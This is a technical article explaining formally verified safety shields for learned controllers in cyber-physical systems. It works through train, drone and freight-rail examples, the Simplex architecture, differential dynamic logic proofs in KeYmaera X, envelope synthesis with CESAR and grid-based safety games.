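# Formally verified safety shields for learned controllers in cyber-physical systems

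## What a safety shield does and what its guarantee says

A safety shield is a software component that sits between a learned controller and the machine it controls. It checks every command against a mathematical model of the machine and blocks or replaces any command not known to be safe. The software and the machine together form a *cyber-physical system*, in which software senses and acts on a physical process, such as a train, a drone or a power plant. Engineers call the physical process the *plant*. A *learned controller* is a control policy produced by reinforcement learning, usually a neural network. It may perform very well, but it has no safety proof. With a shield, the proof concerns the shield and the model, so the network can remain a black box.

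In one example, a train must stop before a fixed point on the line. It is travelling at 20 m/s and can accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s² and brake at 0.8 m/s². Its controller makes a decision once a second, and this interval is called the *control cycle*.

### The control loop and the limits of penalties

In each cycle the controller reads the train's state (the distance left and the speed), picks an action (an acceleration between full braking and full power) and holds it until the next decision. The train's position and speed change continuously between decisions. A mistaken command stays in effect for a full second, during which the train travels about 20 m.

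Reinforcement learning finds the rule for picking actions by trial and error. Its standard setting is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model consisting of states, actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the states that may follow. After every step the learner receives a reward, a number that the designers choose to reflect goals such as punctuality and low energy use. The learner seeks a policy, a mapping from states to actions, that maximizes the expected value of the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. At first the learner does not know where its actions lead, so it has to try them, which is called exploration. Using the best action found so far is called exploitation.

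Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that a learner still uncertain about its environment can choose harmful actions while exploring, and that penalties do not guarantee safe choices even after exploration ends.

Suppose the designers subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the train overruns its stopping point. The learner discovers the penalty only by incurring it, so the train has to overrun during training. It may also overrun after training, because the learner maximizes total reward and the penalty is only one term in that sum. Say braking late and hard earns 2 points more per trip than a cautious approach, before penalties, but causes an overrun once in 1,000 trips, at a penalty of 1,000 points. The expected penalty is 1 point per trip, so braking late still has the higher expected return. A penalty of 10,000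 points would make the cautious approach better. But designers rarely know the probabilities beforehand, and a neural network only approximates the best policy, with no bound on its error in states it seldom met in training.

Experiments show that a learner can still act unsafely when it is penalised for doing so, which means that penalties can't guarantee safety. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, trained a simulated car to drive round a block, with a penalty and a restart each time it hit a wall. The car never crashed with a shield. Without one, its reward rose over time, but it was still crashing when the simulation ended. They also tried very large penalties in a grid world, and the learner trained with them did not reach the maximum reward that the others did. Könighofer and colleagues penalised collisions for a simulated delivery drone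 in wind, and the unshielded drone settled on the shortest and narrowest route, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building. These simulations are too small to establish how often penalties fail in practice.

In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer consider modern autonomous systems too complex for testing alone to make them safe.

### A state can be unsafe before any harm occurs

A shield that intervened only at the stopping point would be useless. From 20 m/s, the train needs 250 m to stop (the square of the speed divided by twice the braking deceleration). If it is 240 m from the point at that speed, it has not yet overrun, but no controller can prevent it from doing so. Even if full braking starts at once, the train passes the point 20 seconds later at 4 m/s.

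Könighofer and colleagues call a state unsafe if a safety violation has already occurred, and dangerous if the environment can force a violation from there whatever the agent does. A shield has to keep the system out of both kinds of state.

The same reasoning applies to actions. At 260 m the train can still stop with 10 m to spare. If it coasts for one cycle, it reaches 240 m at the same speed and can no longer stop in time. Coasting at 260 m is therefore unsafe, even though it does no immediate damage. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre tank with an inflow of up to 2 litres per second and a valve that must keep its setting for three seconds after each switch. Their shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the tank might overflow before the valve can close again.

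### The parts of a shield and one control cycle

To build a shield, people must first write a model of how the plant can move under each action and a safety requirement, here that the train does not pass the point. Together these determine the *safety envelope*, the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever if the model is right, with the actions allowed in each. While the train runs, a check compares each proposed action with the envelope. If the check rejects an action, a simple, verified *fallback controller* takes over, which for the train applies full braking.

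The envelope is based on an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start, stays true through every control cycle and implies safety. The train's invariant is that the distance left is at least the distance needed to stop.

Suppose the train is 300 m from the point, at 20 m/s, and the learned controller proposes full power. The check calculates that after one cycle of full power the train would have covered 20.25 m, reached 20.5 m/s and have 279.75 m left. Stopping from 20.5 m/s takes about 263 m, so the invariant would still hold and the proposal goes through unchanged, even if it is poor driving. After one second, the sensors deliver the new state and the next cycle begins.

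If the learned controller makes the same proposal at 260 m, the check rejects it, because after a second of full power the train would have 239.75 m left and need 263 m to stop. The fallback brakes instead. A second later the train is moving at 19.2 m/s with 240.4 m left and needs 230.4 m to stop, so the 10 m margin is unchanged. The learned controller then makes its next proposal.

In the theorem-proving literature, this check is called a *controller monitor*. It tests at runtime whether the verified model permits the proposed action. A *model monitor* tests whether the last observed movement of the plant is one that the model allows. If a second of full braking slows the train by only 0.5 m/s where the model requires 0.8 m/s, the model monitor's test fails, which gives reason to doubt everything derived from the model.

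A shield can meet the safety requirement and still be too strict, for example by never letting the train leave the platform. A shield is called *permissive* if it blocks few safe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues make permissiveness a design goal, which they call minimum interference, so their shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safety.

### The guarantee is a conditional

If the system starts inside the envelope and every real transition is one the model allows, the system never reaches an unsafe state, whatever the learned controller proposes.

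The proof is by induction over control cycles. The invariant holds at the start. If it holds at the beginning of a cycle, either the proposed action passes the check or the fallback supplies one that does. After such an action, every movement in the model leads to a state where the invariant holds again, and by assumption the model includes the real movement. The invariant therefore holds at the beginning of every cycle, and it implies safety. For a physical system, the proof must also cover the moments between decisions. The proof uses the learned controller only as a source of proposed actions, so the guarantee holds even if the controller is unfinished, faulty or impossible to interpret.

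Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, state this as a theorem. They write the verified model in *differential dynamic logic* (dL), a logic for proving properties of systems that mix discrete control decisions with differential equations:

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

The formula means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies init, the condition safe holds after any number of rounds of a permitted control decision (ctrl) followed by a physical movement (plant). An environment is accurately modelled if, for every state and every action that ctrl permits, plant includes the movement that actually follows. If the environment is accurately modelled, every state the learner visits is safe, including during training. Given a fallback known to be safe, the result also holds for the trained policy.

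Almost all the practical difficulty comes from the assumption about the model. *Model mismatch* is any behaviour of the real system that the model does not include. If wet rails cut the braking to 0.6 m/s², the train needs 333 m to stop from 20 m/s. A shield built for 0.8 m/s² would still let it accelerate with 300 m left, and the train would overrun even though the proof was correct. The guarantee also does not cover perception. A shield can keep a drone out of every state the model labels a collision, but, as Könighofer and colleagues point out, it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

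Alshiekh and colleagues make the condition explicit in how they compute their shields. They solve a game between the system and its environment, in which the system wins any play where the environment does something the model excludes. After such a departure, every action is allowed. A departure does not necessarily lead to failure. In a simulated cruise control that matched the model, Fulton and Platzer found no starting state from which their shielded policy crashed. When they shifted the relative position of the two cars by two units with a probability of 5%, fewer than ten starting states led to a crash. The effect was small, but the set-up was simple and no theorem guarantees the result.

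The guarantee also depends on the system starting inside the envelope. If it starts outside, or a disturbance pushes it out, the shield can only make a best effort, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action available.

The guarantee covers only requirements of the form "something bad never happens". It does not cover liveness properties, such as the requirement that the train eventually arrives. A train that stands still forever violates that requirement without ever being unsafe.

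The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound when the model is probabilistic. Designers use such a model when safety can't be guaranteed in the worst case, for instance because any sensor might fail at any moment. The shield that Könighofer and colleagues describe then allows an action if the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps does not exceed a threshold. This check assumes that the learner will act as safely as possible afterward, which it may not. In their example, each of four steps offers a harmless action and a risky one with a 10% chance of disaster, and the threshold is 10%. The risky action passes the check every time, because choosing the harmless action from then on would keep the risk at 10%. A learner that takes the risky action at all four steps runs a total risk of 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge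 this limitation but accept it, because stricter rules are hard to compute or end up blocking everything.

### Reward shaping, cost constraints and shielding

In their survey, Könighofer and colleagues sort safe reinforcement learning into shaping the reward, adding a separate cost function, and shielding. Reward shaping generalises the penalty approach: designers adjust the reward until safe behaviour earns more of it. With a separate cost function, the learner maximises reward while keeping the expected cost under a limit. In the example of the 2 points, the learner could then no longer make up for overruns beyond that limit by being punctual. However, the limit usually applies to an average over many runs, and the learner estimates that average from costs it has already incurred, so an individual train may still overrun, especially early in training. Shielding acts on each action before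 the plant executes it, and is the only one of the three methods for which Könighofer and colleagues claim formal guarantees.

Shielding requires a model, while reward shaping and cost constraints can work without one. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of shielding but argue that it is unavoidable: if the allowed actions depend on the state, there has to be some information about which actions are allowed where. Their argument holds if no violations are acceptable, even during training. It is weaker if the learner can overrun ten thousand times in a simulator without harm, though it is still unclear what the finished policy will do on real track.

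Designers can also combine the methods, for example by penalising the learner for proposals that the shield rejects. The learner then comes to avoid many of these proposals without ever having caused a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still propose some unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

### From Simplex to shielded learning

The arrangement is older than the interest in learned controllers. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe factories that kept outdated software because one faulty upgrade could stop production. Taking a majority vote among several computers did not help, because upgrading a minority of them had no effect, and a bug in an upgrade to the majority could bring the system down. Their Simplex architecture allowed upgrades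 during operation despite errors in the new modules. They divided the states of a plant into operational, hazardous and mishap states, and defined the safety margin as the shortest distance between operational and mishap states.

Lui Sha set out the principle in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, summarizes it as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. Under the switching rule in Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), the system rejects a command that might lead to instability and lets any other command pass, even if nobody can tell whether it is correct. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a new, complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws first developed for the 747. The normal controller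 should keep the aircraft within the region where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

A Simplex design with a neural network as its complex controller is most of a shield, and it has the same weak point. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha observe in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the system's dynamics, after which the original Simplex design may no longer work.

Two groups independently brought the idea to reinforcement learning, and both published at the 2018 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Alshiekh and colleagues started from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds". Bloem and others had proposed in 2015 to attach a shield to a system to enforce such requirements while it runs. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted this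 to learners with an algorithm that computes the shield from the requirement and a coarse, finite abstraction of the environment.

Fulton and Platzer, who came from theorem proving, start from a model with differential equations and prove it safe in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. They then use the model to derive monitors that restrict the learner to verified actions as long as the plant behaves as modelled. They thought Simplex kept the trusted controller but not the proof about it, and they wanted to keep both. The temporal-logic method produces its envelope automatically, but only after someone has divided the world into finitely many states. Theorem proving works directly with continuous distances and speeds, which suits a train, but its proofs depend on finding an invariant.

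## Writing the system model and proving an envelope from it

A shield's guarantee covers only the movements in its model, so the model must include every movement the train could make. It does not have to predict which of them will happen. If it also includes movements that never happen, the shield becomes stricter than necessary.

### What the model has to contain

The model starts with equations of motion. For the train these are x′ = v and v′ = a, where x is the position, v is the speed, a is the acceleration, and the prime stands for a rate of change.

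The model also needs the actuator limits. The train accelerates at up to A = 0.5 m/s² and brakes at B = 0.8 m/s². A must be a rate the engine never exceeds, and B a rate the brakes always reach, so an engineer in doubt should choose a higher A and a lower B. The control cycle T = 1 s is also a limit, since it is the longest time that can pass before the controller decides again.

Disturbances are forces that the controller does not command, such as wind. In a car model that Fulton and Platzer use, the car must stop behind an obstacle and its speed changes at the rate a + d, where d may take any value between two fixed bounds. They include every value in that range, even unlikely ones, because a disturbance with a probability of 5% can still occur at some point in a long drive. If such a disturbance had an independent 5% chance of occurring in each one-second cycle, the chance of at least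 one during a one-minute drive would be about 95%. As a simplification, the model holds d constant until the next decision, so it does not cover a gust that strengthens halfway through a cycle.

The model also needs bounds on how other agents move. The train model doesn't need them because its stopping point e is fixed. On a real network, a scheduler assigns this point, which railway engineers call the end of movement authority, and keeps other trains beyond it. Suppose instead that e marked the last wagon of another train, and that this wagon could roll backward at up to 1 m/s. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 25 seconds, so the train would need an extra 25 m. But the wagon could keep rolling and hit the train after it had stopped, so no envelope exists for this model. The engineer would have to limit how far the wagon can roll or accept a weaker requirement, for example that the train is standing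 still when the two touch.

### What the model may leave out

Engineers can leave an effect out of the model if it can only make the system safer. *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model* (Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer) leaves curve resistance out of its first estimate of the stopping distance, because that resistance only slows the train. It cannot leave out slopes, because a train going downhill might roll past the stopping point. A 1% downhill slope adds about 0.1 m/s² to the train's acceleration and takes as much away from its braking. For a train that brakes at 0.8 m/s² on level track, this raises the stopping distance from 20 m/s from 250 m to 286 m.

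Whether an effect helps depends on the requirement. Resistance helps a train stop in time, but it would hinder a train that had to clear a level crossing before the gates opened.

The model can also leave out the learned controller and anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the timetable and the energy bill.

### The train as a hybrid program

Models in dL take the form of *hybrid programs*, which combine the statements of a small programming language with differential equations.

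| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := θ | sets x to the value of the expression θ |
| x := * | sets x to any real number |
| ?Q | continues if Q is true, otherwise aborts the run |
| {x′ = f(x) & Q} | follows the differential equation for any length of time during which Q stays true |
| α; β | runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α* | runs α any number of times, including zero |

Several of these statements allow choices, such as which branch runs or for how long, so a hybrid program usually has many possible runs. The formula [α]φ is true if φ holds at the end of every run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ is true if φ holds at the end of at least one.

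Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, write the train model as Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe, with these parts:

```
Init  ≡ A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ x + v²/2B ≤ e
Ctrl  ≡ (a := −B) ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e); a := A)
Plant ≡ t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
Safe  ≡ x ≤ e
```

In Ctrl, the controller may always brake, but it may accelerate only if the test in front of a := A, called the action's *guard*, succeeds. Plant sets a clock t to zero and lets the train move for at most time T. The movement may end at any moment within that limit, and the formula covers every run, so Safe must hold at every instant, not only at the end of each cycle. The condition v ≥ 0 means that braking can stop the train but not push it backward.

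Ctrl leaves open when to accelerate, so it describes a family of controllers. The family includes any neural network or human driver whose choices satisfy the guard.

The model goes back to *European Train Control System* (2009), in which Platzer and Quesel designed a controller from the train system's informal specification and worked out the constraints on its parameters one by one. They also proved the constraints sharp, meaning that no looser ones would prevent collisions.

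### Deriving the envelope and proving it

The derivation begins with the fallback controller. Under full braking from speed v, the train needs v²/2B metres to stop, which is 250 m at 20 m/s. Its invariant is therefore x + v²/2B ≤ e.

The guard for acceleration follows from the invariant, which must still hold after a full cycle at the rate A. By then the train has reached position x + vT + AT²/2 and speed v + AT. Substituting these into the invariant gives x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e, which is the test in Ctrl. At 20 m/s the train would cover 20.25 m during the cycle and then need 262.66 m to stop from 20.5 m/s, so it may accelerate only if it has at least 282.9 m of free track.

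The proof applies the induction over control cycles to this model. The invariant holds at the start because Init contains it. It guarantees safety because v²/2B is never negative, so x + v²/2B ≤ e implies x ≤ e. The harder part is showing that each of the two actions preserves the invariant.

When the train brakes, a = −B, and the sum x + v²/2B changes at the rate v + v(−B)/B = 0. The sum stays constant because the train uses up track exactly as fast as its stopping distance shrinks. Showing this requires differentiating the sum but not solving the equations of motion, so engineers can use the same technique on systems whose equations have no convenient solution.

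When the train accelerates, a = A, and the sum grows at the rate v + vA/B, which is never negative. The sum is therefore largest at the end of the cycle, when the guard ensures that it does not exceed e. With the standard numbers, one second of acceleration adds 32.9 m to the sum, 20.25 m from track covered and 12.66 m from additional stopping distance. The invariant thus holds throughout the cycle, which completes the proof.

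The proof holds for any positive values of A, B and T. *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023), an introduction for readers outside the field, equates one such proof with infinitely many simulations.

The controller of the example train can choose any acceleration u between −B and A, so it needs a guard for every u. Replacing A with u in the formula works well at speed: at 20 m/s, coasting needs 270 m and braking at half force needs 259.9 m. At very low speed the same formula is wrong. Suppose a train is moving at 0.2 m/s with 3 cm left, and the controller proposes braking at 0.4 m/s². The train stops after half a second and 5 cm, overrunning by 2 cm. The formula allows this because it requires only 2.5 cm. It uses the position after a full second, by which time the equations would have the train rolling backward. Trains that stop within the cycle need a separate guard, x +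 v²/(2|u|) ≤ e. This kind of error is easy to miss on paper, but an attempt to prove the faulty guard safe would fail in this case.

### Leaving out the control cycle

Suppose an engineer overlooks that the controller decides only once a second, and permits acceleration whenever the train could still stop by e (x + v²/2B ≤ e). At 20 m/s, the train may accelerate with 250 m left. One second later it has 229.75 m left, is moving at 20.5 m/s and needs 262.66 m to stop. Even if it brakes immediately, it passes e at about 7.3 m/s and stops 32.9 m beyond it.

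The engineer can still obtain a proof by writing x + v²/2B ≤ e into Plant, after the & sign. In the resulting model, movement always ends before the margin runs out, as if the controller took over at that instant. The proof is correct, but only for a controller that reacts instantly.

Setting T too small causes a similar problem. Kabra and colleagues say that train controllers typically react in about one second but often keep a decision in effect for ten. With T = 10 s, the example train would need 615.6 m of free track at 20 m/s before it could accelerate, more than twice as much as with T = 1 s.

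### Proofs that succeed and mean nothing

An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so if no state satisfies Init, then Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe is true whatever the controller does. Suppose an engineer adds the train's data to Init and enters the braking rate as B = −0.8, since braking reduces speed, although Init also requires B > 0. No value of B satisfies both conditions, so a theorem prover will accept the formula, and would accept it even if Safe required that the train never move.

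The remedy is to find one concrete state that satisfies all the assumptions. For the train, x = 0, v = 20 and e = 300 satisfy them with the standard values of A, B and T. Contradictions are harder to spot in larger models. *Train Verification and Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, 2023), for example, shows source code for the American freight train model with 17 conditions on its constants and track data. Each condition has a plain-English comment, such as that the brakes are more powerful than the effect of the slope, so a railway engineer can check the conditions without knowing dL.

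Tests can also make a proof vacuous. A failed test aborts the run, and [α]φ concerns only runs that reach the end. Suppose the engineer puts the acceleration guard in front of both actions. A train at 20 m/s with 260 m left then has no permitted action. The run ends there in the model, so no unsafe state can follow and the proof succeeds. The real train is still moving at 20 m/s, and its shield rejects braking as well as acceleration.

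A useful envelope must therefore also ensure that at least one guard is true in every state where the invariant holds. The train model meets this requirement trivially because braking has no guard. Fulton and Platzer assume in their learning algorithm that the set of permitted actions is never empty. They remark that models that violate this assumption are often broken, although their theorems cover such models too.

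This obligation does not catch the same fault in the plant. If the engineer writes x ≤ e after the & sign, the model contains no movement past e, and the proof becomes trivial at any train speed, even though the controller can always brake. The correct train model has a mild form of this fault. Once a braking train has stopped, v ≥ 0 rules out any further movement with a = −B, so no time can pass in the model while the brakes stay on. This is harmless here because a standing train cannot pass e, but the engineer should ask what enforces each condition after an & sign in reality.

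A proof that the system can reach a goal gives some protection against a model that has stopped running, because it requires at least one run to exist. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) examines a component of the open-source driving software Autoware and proves both that the vehicle stays safe and that some control strategy brings it to its target.

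### KeYmaera X and its trusted core

No algorithm can decide every formula of the form Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe. As Fulton and Platzer explain, developers therefore have to combine their own effort with automation that works in many cases but not all. In KeYmaera X, a person typically supplies the invariant, and the program breaks the claim down into cases until only inequalities between real numbers are left.

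KeYmaera X separates finding a proof from checking it. Programs called *tactics* search for proofs, and users can write their own. Only a small core can certify a step as valid, so a faulty tactic may waste time or fail to find a proof, but it cannot make the core accept a false theorem. The core has 2,000 lines of code, according to the KeYmaera X website. *Formally Verified*, which is about verifying dL itself, counted some 1,700 and considered the tool's correctness as important as that of the systems the tool verifies.

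Besides the core, users have to trust the separate arithmetic solvers to which KeYmaera X passes the remaining inequalities, because a mistake there could also let a false claim through. Extensions can also enlarge the core. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) adds a method for changing a verified model without redoing the whole proof. The refactorings themselves remain tactics, but the method required new axioms and rules in the core, including a restriction on renaming variables that prevents false conclusions.

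*Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) uses an external program to turn the result of a reachability calculation into a dL proof. KeYmaera X checks the proof with its core unchanged, so nobody has to trust the external program. The benchmarks include a system with seven variables, but they cover only safety for a fixed time, whereas an envelope must keep the system safe forever.

### The proof for American freight trains

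The simple train model leaves out slopes, curves, air resistance and the slow response of real brakes. In 2022 Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer proved a controller safe for the US Federal Railroad Administration's freight train model, which includes all four. According to Kabra and colleagues, every earlier proof about train motion had left out at least two of them. The brakes are a large part of the difficulty because a freight train brakes by air pressure, and the change in pressure takes time to travel along the train, so the braking force builds up gradually.

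The argument has the same structure as for the simple train. In every cycle, the controller calculates how far the train would travel if it accelerated for one more cycle and then braked to a stop. If the remaining track is no longer than that, the controller brakes. The first version assumes the worst case, with the steepest permitted downhill slope everywhere, no resistance, and no contribution from the air brakes beyond the braking that is available at once. Its formula is the guard of the simple train, with the effect of the slope added to A and subtracted from B. For the example train on slopes of up to 1%, this would raise the remaining track required to permit acceleration at 20 m/s from 282.9 m to 323.4 m.

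Such a controller is safe but often brakes too early, so Kabra and colleagues tightened the estimate one effect at a time. The slope of a railway line changes gradually, so the slope within the next cycle cannot differ much from the present one. How much it can differ depends on how far the train travels, and therefore on its speed, which in turn depends on the slope. To resolve this circular dependency, they calculated a crude upper bound on the speed, used it to bound the slope, and then used the slope bound to tighten the speed bound. They could have repeated these steps, but each repetition makes the proof longer and improves the bounds by less.

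With air resistance, the exact solution of the equations contains a tangent function, and no algorithm can decide all statements about such functions. Kabra and colleagues therefore replaced the solution with a polynomial and proved that it never underestimates the stopping distance where the controller relies on it. They compared the real train with an imaginary "ghost" train that always runs on the worst possible slope and curve, and showed that the real train never goes faster than the ghost train.

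In the proof, slope and curvature are unspecified functions of position, with bounds only on their size and rate of change. A railway can therefore insert its own track map and train data and keep the guarantee, provided that the data stay within the bounds. Kabra counts 2,545 lines of proof tactics and describes the manual work as "human effort intensive".

In simulations, the verified controller left less track unused than the braking algorithm developed for the Federal Railroad Administration. In one test, a loaded freight train entered a shallow valley at 60 mph (27 m/s). The existing algorithm, which adds generous safety margins to a numerical estimate, stopped the train 2,021 feet (616 m) short of the end of its movement authority. The verified controller stopped it 332 feet (101 m) short. Without its margins, the existing algorithm overshot that point by 9 feet.

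These figures come from a difficult case that Kabra and colleagues deliberately chose. Of the 400 end points they tried, the algorithm without margins underestimated the stopping distance for 19. *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* reports a more modest fourfold reduction in unused track in some scenarios and calls the system a proof of concept. All the comparisons are simulations. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but a train's computer rounds them, so generating trustworthy code is a separate task.

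Kabra and colleagues also show what happens when a train violates the proof's assumption that its locomotives are strong enough to hold it on the steepest slope. In one simulation, an underpowered train standing on a 3% downhill slope began to roll and passed its stopping point before the air brakes had built up enough force to stop it. No controller could have prevented this, because the train was already outside the envelope when it stood still. In another simulation, an underpowered train went over a crest and the verified controller stopped it 528 feet short of the end point, although the theorem did not guarantee this.

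### Filling in the envelope automatically

Inventing the invariant and the guards takes more insight than the rest of the work. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) argue in *CESAR* that engineers are good at describing a system and listing its possible actions, but that finding the exact conditions under which each action is safe is much harder, and that most first designs turn out to be wrong. Their algorithm, CESAR, starts from a sketch of the model with the invariant and the guards left blank, and fills them in.

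CESAR treats the problem as a game between the controller, which picks the actions, and the environment, which sets the length of each cycle, up to T. The largest possible envelope is the set of all states from which the controller can win, meaning keep the system safe forever. This definition does not yet provide a formula that a shield could evaluate, because the game has no fixed number of rounds.

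The algorithm therefore restricts the game, which makes it simpler to solve but harder for the controller to win. In the first step, the controller must choose one action and keep to it forever. If it chooses braking, the repeated cycles are equivalent to one continuous period of braking. The equations then have a simple solution, which gives the familiar condition that the distance left exceeds v²/2B. For each action's guard, CESAR calculates the states from which one cycle of that action leads back to a state satisfying this condition. Every restriction only removes options from the controller, so any state from which it can still win is also safe in the original game.

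The resulting envelope may be too small in general, but it is not for the train, because if braking alone cannot save the train, allowing it to accelerate will not help. Kabra and colleagues formalize this argument by comparing two copies of the system, one that always takes the supposedly best action and one that may take any action.

Other systems have to switch between actions. One example is a robot that cannot stop and can move in only two directions, in a corridor with a corner. In the first stretch of the corridor, neither direction is safe forever, so the robot has to turn at the corner. CESAR finds this by allowing the controller one switch. The larger envelope exists only if the robot travels less than the corridor's width in one control cycle, since otherwise it could pass the opening before its next decision. Another example, a power station that must not give out more energy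 than it has produced, needs two switches.

Kabra and colleagues tested CESAR on eight problems. On a laptop, it produced each envelope in 14 to 49 seconds, with the train the fastest. KeYmaera X confirmed that all eight envelopes were safe, in at most 44 seconds each. Six were also the largest possible, though the researchers checked this by hand. The other two problems, a parachutist and a robot moving along curves, have equations that CESAR could not solve exactly, so it had to approximate.

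The 14 seconds can't fairly be compared with the 2,545 lines of the freight train proof, because CESAR solved the simple train model, without slopes or air brakes, and its published tests do not include the federal one. The running time of its algebra can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. CESAR found no answer for one of the eight within 20 minutes, but it needed 26 seconds after Kabra and colleagues had it simplify intermediate results. The sketch must also list a finite number of actions, so a network that may output any acceleration between −B and A does not fit it directly. However, CESAR's formulas keep A, B and T as symbols, so they apply to any train of the same form, unlike tables computed by numerical methods.

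The algorithm cannot check whether the sketch describes the real plant. People may also have to redo a finished proof when the prover changes. The Autoware proofs mentioned above build on an older model that already had proofs, but those used tactics that current releases of KeYmaera X no longer offer, so the safety and liveness proofs had to be redone from scratch in version 5.1.2. The automated tactics handled most of the invariant, but two parts needed extra case distinctions and algebra by hand.

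Language models are a newer source of invariants. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) includes a proof script for a system that must stay below a maximum temperature. The script's candidate invariant has two alternative conditions, and KeYmaera X confirms within 16 milliseconds that it holds at the start. Language models can be used for this despite their mistakes because the core of KeYmaera X rejects invalid steps wherever they come from. But Kabra and colleagues point out that every synthesis problem has a trivial solution in which the set of controllable states is empty. KeYmaera X would accept this useless answer, so an automated search also needs a measure of how much the envelope permits.

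## Computing an envelope by search, reachability and barrier functions

A proof in dL starts from an envelope formula that a person or a program such as CESAR has proposed. Other methods calculate the envelope numerically from the model, or turn a candidate formula directly into a limit on the controller's commands. These methods often require less insight into the system, but the computation tends to grow very fast with the number of variables, and some of them give weaker guarantees than a proof.

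### Safety games on a finite model

If the model has finitely many states, a search can find the largest possible envelope. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a delivery drone that moves over a grid with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F. In the part of the grid they work through, the drone flies north or east, and a southwest wind may push it northeast instead. They treat the wind as the opponent in a two-player game. The drone picks a direction, and the wind may then divert it. The game does not take into account how likely a gust is.

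The algorithm keeps a list of bad cells, which at first contains only the cells where the drone hits a building. In each round it adds every cell from which, whichever way the drone flies, the wind can push it into a cell on the list. It stops at a *fixpoint*, when a round adds no cells.

Suppose the building fills column 5 from row A to row D, with open air around it. From 4A, flying east hits the building, and flying north lets the wind push the drone into 5B. Round one therefore adds 4A to the list, along with 4B and 4C for the same reason. 4D stays off because flying north from there leads only to 4E or 5E, both free. Round two adds 3A and 3B, and round three adds 2A. A fourth round adds nothing, so the search ends with six dangerous cells. A drone in 2A is three columns from the building, but the wind can push it through 3B and 4C into 5D.

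The envelope consists of the remaining cells and, in each, the actions that cannot lead to a listed cell however the wind blows. In 1A the drone may fly north but not east, since east could take it to 2A. This envelope keeps the drone safe whatever the wind does, and it was computed without guessing an invariant. No larger envelope is safe, because from every cell outside this envelope the wind can cause a crash regardless of the drone's actions.

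The running time is linear in the size of the graph, but the graph can be very large because each state must record everything that affects safety. One drone on this grid has 36 positions, but six drones have 36⁶ joint positions, about 2.2 billion. Könighofer and colleagues say current shielding methods can handle billions of states, and they expect real applications to need far more. Requirements that involve time also add states. For example, if a valve must keep its setting for three seconds, the state must include a counter.

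Engineers can shrink the graph by leaving out information that affects only the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that inspects machines in a factory while transporters move about. Which machines still await inspection affects the robot's reward but not its risk of collision. With 40 machines, dropping this information divides the number of states by 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. In the paper's experiments, the model needed for safety was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full one.

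### Grids over continuous systems

A train's position and speed vary continuously, so the search cannot list every state. The usual remedy is to divide the state space into rectangular cells and solve the game on those. An action leads from one cell to another if it takes at least one state in the first to a state in the second, and the opponent chooses among the cells the action can lead to. Every real movement is therefore a move in the game, so a strategy that is safe on the cells is safe for the train. But the game also allows sequences of moves that no train could make, and on a coarse grid these can prevent the search from finding a safe strategy even when one exists.

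Suppose each cell for the example train covers 10 m of distance and 1 m/s of speed. A second of full braking reduces the speed by 0.8 m/s, so a train at 19.9 m/s slows to 19.1 m/s and remains in the band from 19 to 20 m/s. The opponent can repeat this move in every cycle, so in the game the train keeps braking without leaving its speed band until the distance runs out. The algorithm therefore marks every cell unsafe.

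Bands of 0.5 m/s, with a separate cell for a standing train, do give an envelope, because each cycle of braking now lowers the speed by at least one band. But this envelope requires about 600 m to stop from 20 m/s, while the train needs only 250 m. Finer cells reduce the error, but halving their sides multiplies the number of cells by four in two dimensions and by 64 in six.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) applied such grids to systems that mix continuous motion with sudden and random events. In its main example, a player must keep a bouncing ball from ever coming to rest. Every 0.1 seconds the player decides whether to hit the ball, but a hit works only when the ball is at least 4 m up. The ball loses a random 3 to 15% of its speed at each bounce.

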